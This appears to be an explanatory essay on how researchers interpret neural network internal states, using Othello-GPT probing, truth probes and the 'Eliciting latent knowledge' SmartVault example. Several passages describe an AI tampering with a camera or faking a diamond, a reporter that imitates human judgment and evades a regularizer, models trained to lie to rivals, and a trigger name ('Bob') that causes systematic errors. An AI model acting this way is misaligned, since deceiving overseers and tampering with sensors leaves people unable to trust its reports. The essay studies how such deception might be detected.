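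A network's weights don't show how they were produced. Landau and Keren discuss a thought experiment by Donald Davidson in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" has no evolutionary history, so on a strict historical theory its states have no content. Similarly, someone could type in random numbers and happen to produce the weights of a trained network. Every probe and swap would give the same results on both networks, although on this theory only the trained one represents anything.

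Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman's internal states would have no settled content. The philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees that they would have none at first, but thinks they would gain some as Swampman interacted with its surroundings and learned from feedback. The relevant history is easier to study in networks than in frogs, since developers can keep their training data and rerun the training.

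### What a state shares with the world's structure

On the fourth theory, states represent things as a map does, because the relations between the states match relations between the things. Williams describes several such correspondences. In one experiment, language models' activations for colour words were arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with the activations for similar colours close together. In another, activations for historical events lay along a direction in roughly the order the events happened.

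Max Newman's objection to Russell applies here too, since anyone who looks hard enough can find a correspondence between almost any two structures. Williams therefore asks whether the network *exploits* the correspondence, which requires two things. First, the relation between the states has to affect what the network does. This rules out, for example, slight differences in colour between neurons. Second, the correspondence has to explain the network's success. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

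Merullo and colleagues found a vector that a language model added to its activations when it went from "Poland" to its capital, "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that attention heads make such relations usable because they compute how activations relate to one another. Recurrent networks, an older kind, have no operation that does this.

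A model's internal states might match the structure of colours only because the model exploits the statistics of colour words. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how the colours look, so those statistics have a structure similar to that of the colours. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that two models can arrange their states in similar ways without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

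Complete data about the inside of a network would therefore be enough to determine what its internal states represent only under a version of the use theory that ignores everything outside the network. Under the other theories, what the states represent also depends on where the inputs come from, what the outputs do, what counts as success or how the network was trained.

### The board in Othello-GPT

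Researchers have tested these ideas on a network whose "world" is a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token, and the training data included neither the rules nor the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

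Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained model. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained model. These results suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose to 99.6%, from about 75% for black and white.

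To see why, let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = m × t.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce their product. If the model stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe for colour will fail, even though the activations contain enough information to determine it. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than colours do. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own.

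Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one reading into the other, so both describe the same board position. They differ in which quantity later layers can read directly. Nanda and colleagues found further support for "mine" and "yours" in attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changed. They present the case as a warning against assuming that a network uses the categories people would.

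Both groups intervened on the activations to find out whether the model uses this information. Li and colleagues altered them until their probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by just adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. The method worked even for positions that could never occur in a legal game.

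### A board or a list of moves

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that in Othello, the rules and the moves played so far determine the board. Any claim about the board can therefore be restated as a claim about the list of moves, so someone might say that Othello-GPT represents only the list.

The probe's "mine" can't just mean "I played here", because every Othello move flips at least one disc, and a probe that ignored flips couldn't be 99.6% accurate. But its "empty" could just as well mean "not played yet". Apart from the four centre squares, which start full, a square is empty exactly when its token hasn't appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that the "empty" direction for a square was nearly opposite to the signal that the square's token had already appeared, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86.

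The impossible positions are the best evidence that the model's internal states represent the board. No sequence of legal moves leads to these positions, yet the model predicted which moves would be legal in them. This is much easier to explain if its states stand for separate squares that combine according to the rules than if they only summarise the sequence of moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a different rival to the board, the set of legal next moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, trained models further on a few examples, and checked how the models labelled new games. A model that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they have reached the same board, and differently otherwise. The Othello models instead tended to group boards that allowed the same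 moves. Vafa and colleagues point out that ordinary probes can't reveal this, because both the board and the set of legal moves may be decodable from the activations.

This doesn't refute the evidence from interventions, because Vafa and colleagues measured what a model learns easily when training continues, which may differ from what it uses to predict moves. A model could compute the board in its middle layers and then keep mainly the legal moves, since those are what it has to output. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts. But changing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game.

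Even if the model represents a board, that doesn't determine which square each token stands for. Suppose someone swaps the letters and numbers, so that the token for A4 stands for D1 and vice versa. This reflects the board across a diagonal, which leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The model's weights fit both readings. The token means A4 because Li and colleagues used it for A4 when they prepared the games.

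### True, likely to be said and widely believed

The same problem matters more when researchers try to find out what a language model believes. They usually train a probe on statements labelled true or false. If the probe also classifies new statements correctly, it is supposedly detecting whether the model takes them to be true. The table compares this property with two others the probe might be detecting.

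| Statement | True | Likely to be said | Widely judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| The moon is made of green cheese | No | Yes | No |
| People use only 10% of their brains | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7,919 is the thousandth prime number | Yes | No | No |

Probes are trained mostly on statements like the first two, because researchers need labels they can trust. The three columns are identical for those statements, so the labels can't determine which property the probe has learned. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), the "truth" that language models encode is agreement with the majority of examples in their training data, which seems closer to the other two columns than to truth.

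Testing on more varied statements can rule out some candidate meanings. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) recount that Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe on affirmative statements and it failed on sentences containing "not", so it hadn't learned a general notion of truth. Later researchers found directions that worked across several sets of statements. One group concluded that models use two directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede still worry that "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" would fit the labels about as well as "true".

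### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, centres on the gap between what is true and what people would judge true. In its hypothetical example, an AI system protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose forecasts look good. But a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly then, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account.

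Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can label only the cases they understand, so the training data come from simple plans. Two very different reporters would do well on these data:

- The *direct translator* works out from the predictor's state where the diamond is, and answers accordingly.
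- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the correct answer, so they have the same error on the training data and nothing in the data favours the translator. If a plan fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 cases, a perfect translator matches 995 labels while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000.

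One could also choose between the reporters by some property other than their answers in training. The simulator ignores most of the predictor's state, so one might reward reporters whose answers depend more on that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this reward. It uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations compatible with the video, so its answers depend on the state without reporting what the state implies. Preferring the simplest reporter has the weaknesses discussed earlier, and the simulator might be the simpler reporter.

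The imaginary SmartVault adds a further problem for truth probes, because nobody can label the plans that matter most in it, whereas a researcher can add the statement about the thousandth prime to the data because mathematicians can check it.

### Experiments that separate the candidates

Researchers can still study the problem when they know the answer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a language model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game requires always match. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*, because a probe trained on those trials to detect the truth is numerically identical to one trained to detect the required answer.

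Jayabahu scored the probes on rival trials by how often they gave a higher value to a random trial with a true bit of 1 than to one with a true bit of 0, so guessing gives 0.5. A model trained to play the game lied on every rival trial, so its answers differed from the true bit. At its last layer, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006, which means it ranked the trials almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be recovered from them. Someone who thought of the first probe as a truth probe might wrongly conclude from its score that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

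A probe trained only on ally trials doesn't always follow the required answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, two probes that were both perfect on ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

The bit was in the prompt, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the truth could be decoded, not that the model believed or used it. The remedy also required labels for the rival trials, which Jayabahu had because the experiment set the bit, but which people lack in the SmartVault.

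Other experiments separate the truth from what a model is about to say. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes models that Mallen and colleagues trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still find the right answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a different result for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained a truthfulness probe on the model's first answers, then applied the same probe after the user had replied. Its output moved with the answer the model kept. A user's reply doesn't change the facts, so the probe seems to have tracked the model's current answer at least as much as the truth.

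Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came closer to separating truth from what people would judge true. They had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin and tested two kinds of false statement on the same topics. Some were widely believed in the figure's time, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and the others would have seemed false even then. They scaled the probe's scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

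When Sturgeon and colleagues trained the larger of their two models on a character's answers, the probe's scores for false beliefs from the character's period rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. They conclude that this kind of role-play mostly changes what a model says, not what it represents as true. But the final score suggests that these beliefs already scored well above ordinary falsehoods before training, as one would expect if the probe partly measures how plausible or familiar a statement is. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

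It is also hard to decide what counts as a model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's *default belief* as what it consistently answers as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. The researchers ask each question five times and discard it if the model's answer disagrees with the facts. This makes sense for testing whether a probe can find knowledge that a role-playing model contradicts, but it means that the model's beliefs are true on every remaining question. A probe that detected only truth and a probe that detected only the model's beliefs would therefore both score perfectly. Telling them apart would require questions that the model sincerely answers wrong.

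### Whether causal role is enough for belief

Friedman and Duede argue that even a perfect truth probe would not settle whether a model believes anything. Their main example is *acceptance*, treating a claim as a basis for action without necessarily believing it. An engineer may plan as if a bridge will carry twice the expected traffic without believing it will. Acceptance guides action and has to fit with the person's other plans, so a state that represents an accepted claim can pass many tests for belief.

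People tell a belief from an assumption by changing the circumstances. An engineer designing a bridge may drop an assumption about traffic if less depends on the bridge, but her beliefs about the traffic shouldn't change. They should change if she sees a new traffic survey. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe models across many kinds of conversation, with different stakes, evidence and tools, and that examining the models' internals can't replace this.

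They draw a parallel with research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists had worked out how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The scientists realised only by watching the fish hunt that those signals mainly came from other fish, while prey produced signals confined to a small area. When the scientists tried these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

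Yetman's earlier account suggests a reply to this argument: carrying information about something and playing the right causal role in behaviour related to it is enough for a state to represent that thing. Yetman doesn't extend this to beliefs, but someone could. The difference between belief and acceptance would then be a difference in causal role, since new evidence changes belief and new stakes change acceptance. Researchers could vary the evidence and the stakes in the prompt and record what happens to the state.

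The two sides overlap. Yetman's test of causal role includes behaviour, because altering the state must change what the system does in a way that fits the proposed content. Someone who varies the stakes while recording activations is doing much of what Friedman and Duede recommend. The two sides still disagree about whether the internal state matters once the behaviour is known. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) judges beliefs by how well they predict a model's decisions, and leaves open whether they require any particular internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this approach with the view that a believer must have some internal structure that reflects the proposition believed.

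The results for role-playing models show why it may be unwise to rely on only one kind of evidence. When challenged, the larger model defended its character's false beliefs 62% of the time after a more intensive form of character training, compared with 14% after the simpler training. This behaviour suggests that the model had largely adopted the beliefs, but the probe suggests it had not, since the probe's scores for those beliefs rose by only 0.12 and stayed far below the scores for true statements.

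Varying the circumstances is also harder with a language model than with an engineer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model's beliefs change easily with the context, and that a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model's state changes when a prompt raises the stakes, the model may have accepted the claim without believing it. But the prompt may also have changed what the model believes, or started a story in which a character believes something else.
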